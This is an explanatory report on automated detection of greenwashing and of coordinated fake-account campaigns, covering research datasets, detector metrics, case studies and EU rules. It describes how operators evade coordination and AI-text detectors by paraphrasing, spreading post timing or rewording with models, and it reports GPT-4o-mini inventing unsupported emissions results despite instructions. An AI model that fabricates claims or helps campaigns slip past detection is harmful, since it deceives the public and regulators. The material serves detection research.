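*Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies that cover parts of this process. Models score above 90% at finding climate-related text, although the category's boundaries are unclear. One widely used classifier labels "The company produced 10 million solar panels this year" as climate-related and the same sentence about computers as unrelated, even though a solar panel maker might only be reporting its output.

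Sorting the claims is harder, because people disagree about how to classify them. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between human labellers, with 1 meaning complete agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. Labellers looking for green claims reached 0.82 on marketing tweets but only 0.47 on paragraphs from company reports. When they had to separate specific paragraphs from vague ones, they reached 0.17. A model trained on those labels scored 77%, but that score measures how well it reproduced judgements on which the labellers barely agreed.

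Weighing evidence is also hard for AI models. In one test, models had to find where a company's documents took a position on a climate policy, identify the policy and classify the position. They scored between 31% and 57%, depending on how strictly the researchers treated near misses.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are greenwashing, and a detector flags 140 claims, including 45 of the 50. Its recall is 45/50, or 90%, but its precision is only 45/140, or 32%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score,

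F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 47%.

The same detector scores much higher on a test set of 1,000 claims in which half are greenwashing. It still catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent claims, which gives 450 correct flags and 50 false ones. Precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. Calamai and colleagues warn about this drop in F1 from 90% to 47% because most of the studies they reviewed trained and tested their models on fairly balanced data.

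| Share of claims that are greenwashing | Precision of this detector |
|---|---|
| 57% | 92% |
| 40% | 86% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1.6% | 13% |

Three of these shares come from real investigations. Australia's consumer regulator found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses in 2022, and an international sweep found them on 40% of about 500 websites in 2020. The 1.6% figure comes from a sample of Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The sweeps counted businesses and websites rather than sentences, so the table is only a rough guide. But it shows that a detector's precision on one collection of texts may be useless for predicting its precision on another.

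Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. A program that flagged nothing would judge 950 of the 1,000 claims in the example correctly. *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023) reported an accuracy of 86% for its best model, but an F1 score of only 0.67.

A journalist looking for leads can tolerate low precision, since checking a false alarm takes an hour or two. A regulator or newspaper that publishes a list of greenwashers needs high precision, because each false alarm may damage an honest company and invite a lawsuit.

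### What the detectors measure

Calamai and colleagues found no large dataset of verified greenwashing. Such a dataset is hard to build because definitions are vague, a labeller may need several documents to judge one sentence, and researchers who publish a list of offenders risk being sued for defamation. When Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues wrote *EmeraldMind* (2025), the only public collection they knew of contained 91 claims.

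Most systems measure a proxy for greenwashing, something that might accompany it and is easier to label. One common proxy is the share of a company's commitments that lack specifics, known as the "cheap talk index". Others are a very positive tone and a gap between how much a company writes about the environment and how well a rating agency scores it. Hardly any researchers have checked their proxy against real cases. One system compared the wording of tweets with a profile of deceptive language and gave a high greenwashing score to a tweet that only invited people to read about a company's low-carbon commitment on its website.

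Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings are a poor substitute for a company's record. Several of the reviewed studies found that companies with longer or more complex reports get higher ratings, so rating agencies may be rewarding the writing.

Some of the proxy studies bear on reputation laundering. Gorovaia and Makrominas compared companies that had violated environmental rules with those that had clean records. The violators' reports were longer, more positive, harder to read and more focused on the environment. Kang and Kim found that periods of unusually positive reporting followed environmental controversies. A campaign to bury a bad record would produce this pattern, but so would an honest company that had just paid for a clean-up and had more to report.

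### Three recent systems

EmeraldMind covers the last two steps, retrieving evidence and judging it, so it has to be given the claim to check. Kaoukis and colleagues extracted facts from 37 company ESG reports and stored them as a knowledge graph, a network linking each company to its factories, targets and measurements. The graph has 53,748 entries, nearly half of them measurements. To check a claim, the system searches the graph and the text of the company's reports, and a model then either gives a verdict with a justification or abstains.

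The researchers tested it on the 51 GreenClaims cases for which they had reports, and on 620 claims that a language model had written from news articles and then labelled, so the test would treat any labelling errors as correct answers. The table compares the best version of the system with the same model working from memory. Both were given a few examples.

| Test set | Evidence | Claims answered | Correct answers |
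|---|---|---|---|
| GreenClaims (51 claims) | None | 16 | 16 |
| GreenClaims (51 claims) | Company reports | 39 | 36 |
| Model-written claims (620) | None | 121 | 114 |
| Model-written claims (620) | Company reports | 463 | 388 |

Without evidence, the model answered few questions and was nearly always right. With evidence, it answered 342 more of the model-written claims and got 274 more right. That is a real gain, but a program that always answered "not greenwashing" would have been right on 395 of the 620 claims. The comparison is a little unfair to EmeraldMind, which abstains on purpose and, unlike that program, catches greenwashing. But it shows why Calamai and colleagues want every study to report such a baseline. Only 9% of the papers they reviewed did so.

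*Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection* (Braun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the second step. It uses a dataset from *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) of 2,004 labelled statements from the reports of companies listed in Singapore. Each label records a topic, such as waste, and whether the company's action on it is "implemented", "planning" or "indeterminate", a category that covers vague or evasive language. Ong, Mao and colleagues note that the labels are not meant to settle whether a statement is greenwashing.

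Companies can change the subject of their reports, so a useful detector must also work on topics missing from its training data. Braun and colleagues trained models to place statements with similar labels close together in their internal representations, and to treat the three labels as steps on a scale from talk to action. The best model, a version of Google's T5, reached an F1 score of 68% on familiar topics and 49% on new ones, compared with 65% and 45% for ordinary training.

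According to the paper, the method also helped five larger models on familiar topics without hurting them on new ones. But in its own results, four of the five did 0.6 to 3.4 points worse on new topics than with ordinary training. Commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o, scored about 36 to 42% on the new topics without special training. Today's models are much stronger and may do better.

In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) studied 1.2 million climate-related advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They asked six small open-weight models whether each advertisement was greenwashing, and had three research assistants judge a random sample of 1,000. The assistants found greenwashing in about 16 of these (1.6%), and the models flagged far more. Llama 3.2, with only three billion parameters, came closest to the human judgements.

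The comparison was not quite even, because the assistants could spend up to five minutes researching an advertisement's background, while the models were given only its text and the name of the page. Small models may also be bad at this task. Either way, over-flagging is a serious problem when real cases are this rare. A model that wrongly flagged only one innocent advertisement in 20 would produce 49 false alarms in the sample, three times the number of real cases.

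Kubinec and Mahajan therefore treated the models' answers as noisy clues and combined them with others, such as whether the text mentioned carbon capture. Their statistical model classified 3.1% of the advertisements as greenwashing with high probability and 18.7% as innocent, and left the other 78% undecided. To anchor the scale, they assumed in advance that the phrase "natural gas" points towards greenwashing and "fossil fuel" away from it, because fossil fuel companies favour the first phrase in their own advertisements. Their finding that these companies greenwash more than other advertisers is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

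The researchers also report that much of the greenwashing came from organisations with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry. The models could not have detected these links from the wording, so the researchers had to match the pages against published lists of companies and lobby groups. This is closer to searching for hidden coordination than to checking claims.

### A true claim and a missing spill

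Suppose a chemical company spills solvent into a river in March and tells the regulator but not the public. In December it truthfully announces, "We planted 50,000 trees this year."

A claim checker will pass this sentence. It gets the best possible marks in the second step because it is clearly environmental, is specific, and describes a completed action. EmeraldMind would then retrieve the eight passages in the company's reports that most resemble the claim, which would be about trees. It would also search the graph for the kinds of facts the claim mentions and for measurements similar to it. The evidence supports the claim, and the verdict "not greenwashing" is correct for this sentence alone.

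The company's reports don't mention the spill, so the search can't find it there. Even if page 80 did mention it, the system would probably miss it, because a passage about solvent doesn't resemble a sentence about trees.

A test for omission has to start from the company instead of the sentence, and it needs several things that a claim checker lacks:

- a list of events from outside the company, such as regulators' incident logs, court records and news reports
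- a way to tell which events belong to the company, which may run the plant through a subsidiary with a different name
- a rule about which events are serious enough to mention, and where (nobody expects a spill in a tweet about trees, but readers of an environmental report do)
- all the places where the company might have disclosed the event, since the program has to search them before it can call anything missing.

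Reporting standards can help show what a company has left out. According to *SARA* (2026), the European Union's standards for sustainability reports contain about 1,700 requirements, and an assessment of what matters for each company determines which of them apply. The paper describes an assistant for auditors that suggests which passages address each requirement and predicts whether they fulfil it, so auditors can see which requirements a report leaves unanswered.

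A program that reads only a company's report can't detect whether the sentence "We had no significant spills" is false. It has to compare the report with an outside list of spills, and gaps in that list limit its recall. If regulators log 60% of spills and the program links 80% of those to the right company, its recall can't exceed 48%. Differences in wording lower its precision. A report that admits to a "loss of containment" has disclosed the spill, but a program that looks for the word "spill" would wrongly flag the company for omitting it.

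Auzepy and colleagues, whose work Calamai and colleagues review, tried a simple version of such a test. They found little about the fossil fuel industry in banks' climate reports, although the banks had invested heavily in it. The comparison worked because investments leave an independent record.

People already judge companies' claims against their records. In 2022 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority ruled against posters in which the bank HSBC said it was helping to plant two million trees. The authority did not dispute the tree planting but objected that the posters left out the bank's own contribution to emissions, including its financing of oil and gas companies, which HSBC had described in its annual report. Such rulings also provide verified cases for the datasets that researchers lack.

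### Writing past the detector

A company can have a language model rewrite its reports to look specific and active. Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging It, Washing It*, using European companies' answers to CDP, a non-profit that collects climate disclosures and publishes an "A List" of the best performers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini greenwash 100 answers from companies that were not on the list. The same model then scored the results, and was told to consider accuracy, specificity and completeness but ignore length.

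| Version of the answers | Average score (1 to 5) | Average win rate against other companies' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48% |
| Rewritten with orders to keep the facts and length | 3.20 | 51% |
| Rewritten with orders to keep the facts | 3.52 | 59% |
| Rewritten freely | 3.59 | 62% |

These gains look modest, but the original scores of good and bad companies were not far apart. When the model had to keep the facts but could write more, rewriting reduced the distance between the answers and those of A List companies from 0.17 to 0.03, where zero means that the two groups have identical scores. Rewriting had less effect when answers were compared in pairs, reducing the distance from 0.24 to 0.11.

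One company had written, in poor English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigeration gas. When the model had to keep the facts and length the same, it only improved the grammar. When it could write more, it added "advanced energy-efficient technologies" and a dedication to "environmental stewardship". With no restrictions, it also invented a 10% reduction that the company had supposedly already achieved. In several cases, the model made up results even though the researchers had told it not to.

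A checker could test the invented 10% by asking for records of the company's gas purchases. Evidence would do little against the claim about unnamed technologies, because no record could contradict it. Chuang and colleagues also point out that company officers must sign these disclosures, so an invented result brings a legal risk that a fashionable phrase doesn't.

The experiment used one small model as both writer and judge, and tested a scoring system rather than a detector of vague language. The survey by Calamai and colleagues describes a more direct attack on a classifier trained to find green claims in tweets. The classifier was sensitive to swapped characters and words, which suggests that it relied more on particular words than on meaning.

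A launderer may not need any of these tricks, because vagueness detectors already pass true claims about specific, completed actions. A company with a spill to hide can publish the number and species of the trees it planted and the name of the forest, and it will score better the more precise it is.

### Rules on environmental claims

Since 27 September 2026, the European Union's Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive has banned much of the vague language that the detectors look for. Clancy (2026), in *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*, calls it stricter and more prescriptive than the previous rules. Companies may no longer describe a product as "green" or "eco-friendly" in general terms. According to Goodlede's summary of Clancy's article, they also can't claim carbon neutrality based on offsets alone, and they must have promises about the future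 independently verified. Fines can reach 4% of the related revenue.

According to European Commission figures, three out of four products on the EU market carried a green claim, and over half of the claims were vague, misleading or unfounded. The figures are cited in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups. Almost half of the 230 ecolabels in use had weak verification or none.

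But Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, points out that companies have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. In 2023 the Commission proposed a separate Green Claims Directive to settle how companies must substantiate their claims, but negotiations stalled in 2025. The law therefore helps much more with the second step of an automated check, where a list of forbidden words will catch a good deal, than with the third and fourth. It also pushes companies towards specific claims. One provision comes close to addressing omission, since it forbids a company to make a claim about its whole business that is true only of a part. The tree planter would break that rule if it called itself a green company, but not if it advertised how many trees it had planted.

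Britain relies on general consumer law. The Competition and Markets Authority's 2021 Green Claims Code tells businesses that their claims must not hide or leave out important information. Since April 2025 the regulator has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without going to court first, under the same law that bans fake reviews. Wong (2026), who works for the climate consultancy South Pole, warns in *EmpCo* that the EU's rules also matter to British companies that sell to consumers there.

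In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission publishes the Green Guides, which explain which environmental claims it considers deceptive. The guides don't have the force of law, so the agency has to show in each case that a claim misled consumers. The agency last revised the guides in 2012 and opened a review in 2022. Securities laws cover claims made to investors. In 2023, DWS, the fund manager owned by Deutsche Bank, agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $25 million to settle charges that included overstating how much its funds considered ESG factors.

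In all three places the law can treat an omission as misleading, but mostly when the missing fact matters to a purchase or an investment. A shopper choosing a detergent may have no legal right to be told about a river spill at another of the company's plants. People who live by the river have a stronger interest in the spill, but the advertisement isn't meant to sell them anything.

### Claims about human rights

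The early steps carry over quite well to human rights. Of the 2,723 labelled pairs of topic and action in the dataset that Braun and colleagues used, 401 concern the workplace and 328 concern the safety of workers and consumers. As with claims about emissions, "we trained 4,000 supervisors to recognise forced labour" counts as an implemented action and "we respect the dignity of every worker" counts as indeterminate. Because performance drops so much on new topics, a detector would need training on human rights material before anyone relied on it.

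Evidence is the bigger difficulty. A factory's emissions can be measured in standard units, often with a meter and a regulator to check them, but nobody keeps a comparable measure of intimidation. Witnesses may be afraid to speak, and a government accused of abuses often controls the courts, the statistics and access to the place where they happened. When the Rapid Support Forces held El Fasher, a checker that looked for evidence about life in the city would have found satellite images, refugees' accounts and thousands of posts about open markets. A system that gave verdicts only when the evidence was good enough would often have to give none, which would help the accused.

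Reputation laundering also often relies on carefully chosen true statements. The Hanover Institute's reports for Israel answered accusations of genocide by noting that no court had given a verdict. A claim checker would find no verdict and mark the statement as supported. It would miss the omission unless it knew that a United Nations commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide, the opposite of what a reader would probably infer.

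A test for omissions could build on existing reporting requirements. The EU's reporting standards require companies within their scope to disclose severe human rights incidents in their workforce if the subject is material to them. Governments that have ratified human rights treaties must report regularly to United Nations committees, and campaign groups send those committees "shadow reports" on what the governments left out. A program could compare the two sets of reports and list the abuses that appear only in the shadow reports. A person would still have to judge each accusation, because campaign groups make mistakes and have their own aims.

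## Finding hidden coordination

A network of fake accounts can praise a company without making any false claims, so fact-checking the posts may not expose them. The deception is about who controls the accounts. In *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019) count astroturfing as disinformation even when every message is true, because it gives a false impression of independent popular support.

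One post rarely reveals who controls an account, since a genuine supporter could have written it. Researchers therefore look for behaviour that independent people would be unlikely to share. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) give the example of several Twitter accounts passing the same names around, which is hard to put down to coincidence even though changing a name is normal. Bot-detection software judges accounts one at a time and misses much of this coordination. In two of the three cases where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like bot scores.

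### The South Korean secret service

In December 2012, days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition congressman found an agent of the National Intelligence Service in an office that the service was using for a covert Twitter campaign supporting the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. The agent stayed locked inside for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files, but prosecutors recovered emails that listed the campaign's accounts. A court later published 1,008 account names. Keller and colleagues could therefore study known fake accounts without first guessing what a fake account looks like.

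They explain the accounts' behaviour by the different interests of the service and its agents. The service needed the accounts to look like many real people, while the agents needed to finish the day's work. Supervisors collected figures on tweets and new followers but don't seem to have rewarded believable personas, so the agents copied and pasted. In a 10% sample of Twitter, the accounts posted about 100,000 original tweets, of which some 45,000 appeared under more than one account. More than half of the duplicates were posted in the same second. The accounts were busiest in office hours, and their activity collapsed after the discovery.

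Keller and colleagues then searched the sample for other accounts that shared tweets in this way and found more than 800. When they checked later, fewer than 10% of these suspected accounts were still active on Twitter, compared with 40% of randomly chosen accounts. That fits a campaign that shut down its accounts quickly.

### From posts to clusters

The search has six steps, which later studies vary.

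1. Investigators choose a kind of behaviour that a hidden organiser might produce, such as sharing the same link, and collect posts on the subject. They drop accounts with too few posts to judge.
2. They link two accounts that did the same thing within a short window. Keller and colleagues used one minute.
3. They weight each link, so that it counts for less if the two accounts post a great deal or if the item they shared was popular.
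4. They discard weak links and look for clusters of accounts that remain connected. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% of links in two of their case studies.
5. They run the same search on ordinary users who discuss the same subject and post about as often.
6. They look for outside confirmation, for instance in leaked documents or by contacting the supposed authors.

A simple weight for the third step comes from Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*:

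w = c / √(n₁n₂),

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two accounts.

Suppose two accounts that praise a mining company have posted 40 and 90 times, with 12 matches. Their link has a weight of 12 / √(40 × 90) = 12 / 60 = 0.20. Two news channels have posted 900 and 1,600 times and have 60 matches because they cover the same events. Their link has a weight of 60 / √(900 × 1,600) = 60 / 1,200 = 0.05. Counting matches alone would make the news channels look five times as suspicious as the accounts praising the company. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had this problem in their first tests, where large ordinary channels ranked above the fake ones. They score each account by adding the weights of its five strongest links, so an account with five links of 0.20 scores 1.0.

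### Comparing with ordinary users

The fifth step is to check the result against ordinary users, to see whether it is meaningful. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) applied the one-minute rule to the campaigns that Twitter had exposed and to the South Korean one. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the rule found 74% of the accounts on average. For comparison, the study picked ordinary users in the same country who posted about as often, and a second group who had also used the campaign's hashtags. In the Russian campaign aimed at Americans, the rule caught more than 80% of the fake accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary ones.

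They also tested a real grassroots campaign, in which German Twitter users urged one another to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants matched one another's posts no more often than random users did. Grassroots supporters copy and vary what they see over hours or days, while paid staff tend to react to the same instruction at once.

Fake accounts, like greenwashing claims, can be so rare that even a 1% error rate produces more false alarms than correct detections. In a debate with 500 fake accounts among 100,000, the rule would catch about 370 of them and flag almost 1,000 genuine users. Twitter may also have found the campaigns by a similar method, which would make the 74% detection rate too high. The South Korean accounts don't have this problem because they came from court records.

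Genuine users sometimes coordinate too. When Pacheco and colleagues searched for accounts that posted identical sequences of hashtags around the 2018 American elections, the largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts. All of them had posted through an app that sent President Trump a tweet whenever somebody died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but they may have belonged to supporters of gun control who had signed up for the app. Pacheco and colleagues stress that their method doesn't reveal intent, and recommend that a person inspect each cluster. Truthy, an early system for finding astroturfing, left the final judgment to its users for the same reason, according to *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020).

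A cluster can also arise by chance or because many people react to the same news. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied 26 known operations and found unusually dense clusters in almost all the data they examined, but some had nothing to do with the operation. When they combined seven kinds of behaviour, such as sharing links and replying to the same post, typically only 4 to 22% of the accounts in the flagged group belonged to the operation, even though the researchers had told the software how large the group should be.

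Their remedy is to estimate how often two accounts would post so close together if they were independent. A program repeatedly redraws the times of their posts at random and counts how often they fall as close together as the real ones did. The result depends on how "independent" is defined. If the program spreads each account's posts evenly over the period when the account was active, 81% of the cases should be easy to detect. If it draws the times from the moments when everybody else was sharing the same item, only 36% should be. The stricter test avoids flagging people who respond to breaking news, but it also misses campaigns that do.

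### When a model rewords every post

The South Korean agents duplicated tweets because rewording them took time. An operator with a language model can word the same message differently for every account, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how this affects detection. They took real posts from up to 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025 and added fake channels whose posts a model had written. These channels spread fictional stories, such as one about an invented relief group diverting aid convoys. Each fake channel also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover.

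The table shows how well each detector separated fake from real channels. A score of 1 means every fake channel ranked above every real one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector matches | Favourable case | Score | After a change of tactics | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting times | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
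| Similar wording | Reworded posts that share invented names | 0.86–0.93 | Only five fake channels | 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector that matched links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped using links. Another detector compares the meaning of posts. It turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its content, and counts two posts as a match if their lists are close enough. It found campaigns that mixed Russian and English as easily as those in one language.

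The method scored 0.87 to 0.94 against quiet campaigns, but an analyst who checked its ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. The weight formula gives quiet channels low scores. A channel with ten cover posts and four campaign posts a day, each of which matches once, has links of 4/14, or 0.29, and a total score of 1.4. With one campaign post a day, the links shrink to 1/11 and the score to 0.45. In one July week, a tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44 without belonging to any campaign, because they relayed the same agencies or echoed one another.

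Lowering the threshold to catch the quiet campaigns therefore flags real channels too. In the hardest case, the detector had to flag 17% of the real channels to find 80% of the fake ones. It flagged about 30% of real channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Some groups are too small for exact rates, but a platform that removed channels on this basis would silence some political communities much more than others.

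Detection may get harder as ordinary people use AI too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where a model wrote for all the channels. The simulated versions of the real channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real channels had, and every detector failed.

Behaviour over an account's lifetime is harder to disguise than wording. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, compared 99 Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency with about 12,000 ordinary users. They recorded only the type and order of each user's actions, such as starting a discussion or replying to a comment. A classifier trained on these sequences reached an F1 score of 94.9%, against 91.2% for one that used the text. With only the first three actions, the gap widened to 91.4% against 74.2%, because the Russian accounts tended to start several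 discussions straight away, while newcomers usually reply first. The data end in 2018, and an operator who knows about this pattern can have new accounts reply first.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026) models when accounts post, adjusts the result with a language model's reading of their posts, and reports outperforming earlier methods on five real information operations.

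### The evidence from Sudan

The hashtag campaign after the fall of El Fasher shows how these tests work in practice. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* classed about 19,000 of some 21,000 accounts as bots or highly coordinated.

The most telling sign is the accounts' age. Of 5,881 accounts that used the hashtag "Al-Burhan's Army Rejects the Ceasefire", 4,787 (81%) were created in the same five months, and about 2,500 in a single month. News can bring many new users to a platform at once, but shock at the massacre can't explain the spikes the report mentions in August and September 2025, before the city fell.

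In a sample of posts from all the hashtags, 96% came from X's web app instead of its phone apps. Somebody running many accounts from a desk would produce this pattern. Marc Owen Jones, who wrote the report, says that people usually post about politics from phones, but the methods section doesn't include the percentage for other Sudanese hashtags.

The third statistic is that about 95% of accounts had almost no interaction with others. About 21% had a single connection, and 74% had two, which nearly always meant the account was connected only to itself. Ordinary people who post once under a hashtag and get no reply would look the same.

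The total of 19,000 comes from a score that adds penalty points for suspicious features. Jones chose the features from earlier research and set the weights by hand. Accounts get points for very high activity, starting at 100 tweets or likes a day, for an empty biography, for a name full of digits and for having been created in August or September 2025. They get many more if they are new and have hardly posted.

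This reasoning is partly circular. The score penalises accounts for belonging to the spike, so the spike can't count as independent evidence that the flagged accounts are bots. This objection doesn't apply to the 81%, which covers everyone who used the hashtag. Innocent people can also collect several penalties. A Sudanese refugee who joined X in September 2025, accepted the suggested name with its digits, left the biography blank and posted twice about the war would collect points on four counts. An activist who posted 100 times a day about a relative in the city would be penalised for posting too often.

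Researchers have long used simple rules to identify likely astroturfers. *Tweeting for and Against Public Health Policy*, a study of the reaction to an anti-e-cigarette campaign in Chicago, flagged users who met two of three conditions: a new account, a name that mixed letters and numbers, and many more accounts followed than followers. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) warns that simple rules, such as those based on follower counts and posting rates, lead to errors.

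Jones's methods section reports no error rate for the score. A good test would be to score people who used other hashtags about the war in the same weeks, including those supporting the army, as Schoch and colleagues did with their comparison groups. If the score flagged a third of them, the figure of 19,000 would need a large correction. There would still be evidence of coordination, because the regular switching from slogan to slogan doesn't depend on the score.

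### Detectors of machine-written text

Software that estimates whether a model wrote a text works worst on short texts, which campaigns produce most. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023 and warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, the length of several full-length tweets. In OpenAI's tests, the detector caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it six months after releasing it.

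Editing defeats many detectors. In a 2023 experiment by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, a detector called DetectGPT caught 70% of machine-written passages when set to flag only 1% of human ones. After another model paraphrased the machine-written passages, it caught 5%. Many texts also aren't simply human-written or machine-written. *PADBen* (2025) found that when a model paraphrased human writing, the result stayed about three times as close in meaning to the original as to text the model wrote itself.

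Detectors are also more likely to wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors treated simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share labelled as AI-written fell to about 12%.

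Detectors have improved since 2023, and they can do well when their makers know what to look for. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier to tell their model's posts from real ones in the same channels, and it scored 0.96 on the scale used in the table. But investigators seldom know which model a campaign used or have thousands of its posts to learn from. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) explains that political posts are especially hard to classify because people edit them, translate them or mix in genuine quotations. It therefore avoids claiming that AI wrote a given post.

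Correctly identifying whether a chatbot wrote a message does not show whether the message is deceptive. Honest press officers use chatbots too, and the Chinese officials who secretly posted for Zhanggong's propaganda office wrote their own messages.

### Watermarks and labels

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into a model's output. In a common design for text, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each token, and the software nudges the model towards one half, called the favoured half. Readers don't notice this, but somebody with the rule can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of the tokens in human writing.

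If a watermark raises the share of favoured tokens from 50% to 70%, a 60-token post would contain about 42 of them. About one human post in 750 would reach 42 by chance, so checking a million human posts would produce over 1,300 false alarms. A watermarked 400-token article would contain about 280 favoured tokens, which human text would practically never reach by chance. If somebody rewrites half of the 60-token post, the expected count falls to 36 or fewer, and about one human post in 13 reaches 36 by chance. The investigator can recover some certainty by pooling all the posts from one account.

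Watermarks work only if the developer adds them. Google has marked text from its Gemini app since 2024, but an operator can run an open-weight model that adds no watermark or ask it to reword marked text.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply generative models to ensure that machines can detect the output as artificial, except where the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 gave systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

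Organisations that use AI must also disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Honest newspapers need this exception, but a reputation management firm could use it for a fake local news site by naming an editor. Covert operators outside the EU are unlikely to comply. Even if an article about a mining company is labelled as AI-generated, readers can't tell from the label that the company paid for it.

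### Who is the client?

Coordination analysis finds accounts that work together, and the timing of their activity may hint at where the operators are. Schoch and colleagues found that campaigns linked to Muslim-majority countries tended to slow down on Fridays, while other campaigns tended to slow down at weekends. But a contractor in one country can work for a client in another, so the operators' location may not show who hired them.

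Political alignment is even weaker evidence, though changes in it can be revealing. Jones also tracked about 310 long-running fake accounts across the Middle East. They criticised Qatar around the 2022 World Cup and later praised its aid and mediation, as its neighbours repaired relations with it. In 2024 they briefly tried to rehabilitate Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, while some Arab governments were doing the same. Ordinary sympathisers seldom change their minds in step with diplomats, so a link to a government is plausible. But several governments in the region were moving in the same direction, and a contractor trying to please one of them would behave the same way.

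Platforms know more than outside researchers. Schoch and colleagues note that Twitter used internet addresses, information from other companies and tips from law enforcement, but never published its exact method. Outsiders therefore have to trust its attributions or find their own documents.

Leaks have provided the firmest evidence of hidden coordination. The South Korean emails included passwords, instructions and the names or initials of the agents behind each account, and the Zhanggong emails showed which government office collected the posts. Contracts are the next best source. American law required the firms that built websites for Israel to file their contracts, but it doesn't apply when a company hires a consultant to defend its own record.

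AI companies' logs are the newest source of evidence. They can contain instructions and internal reports that can't be recovered from public posts, but they are more reliable for identifying who used the AI than who paid for the work. OpenAI, for example, could read the Russian operators' reports on their Latin American campaign but did not learn the name of the superior who received them.

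## Whether a model can recognise the purpose of a request

A campaign shows up in a model's logs only after its operators have started using the model. A model could stop some campaigns earlier by declining to write for them, but it would first have to infer the purpose of a request from its wording and context, an ability called intent recognition.

A model can recognise the purpose of a request most easily when the harm is in the request itself, as with a demand for a bomb recipe. Reputation launderers mostly ask for text that is true, polite and lawful, and they have no reason to mention the wrongdoing, the wish to bury it or the hidden sponsor. Jeffrey Epstein's consultants could have asked a chatbot for web pages about science and philanthropy without mentioning his conviction. A model today would recognise Epstein's name, but probably not that of a provincial official or a mine manager.

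The model also can't determine where its text goes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that a model running inside another company's software can't determine whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. If a letter-writing platform sends it 20,000 requests for one letter each, the model handles each request as if it were the only one.

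### One request in four contexts

Suppose a user asks for ten upbeat articles about a mine's community programme, which really does pay for a clinic and school scholarships. The table shows how much a model can infer about the purpose of this request in different contexts.

| Context | What a model could infer | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost certainly ordinary publicity | Write the articles |
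| Attached files show a spill that the mine has concealed | The company is hiding something, and the articles may help | Raise the spill and ask about it before writing |
| The user wants to post the articles under invented names | The campaign will deceive readers about who is speaking | Decline the invented names and offer to write under the company's name |
| The user attaches a public statement admitting the spill | The company is defending itself openly | Write the articles and link to the statement |

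Most people who ask for articles about a mine without giving any context work for the mine or its publicity agency and have a newsletter to fill. Asking for ten articles proves little, since a monthly newsletter would use them up in less than a year. A request to put "river spill" in every headline would be more suspicious, because it suggests an attempt to flood the search results for a scandal. A model with web search may find reports of past accidents, but it won't find a spill that the mine has concealed.

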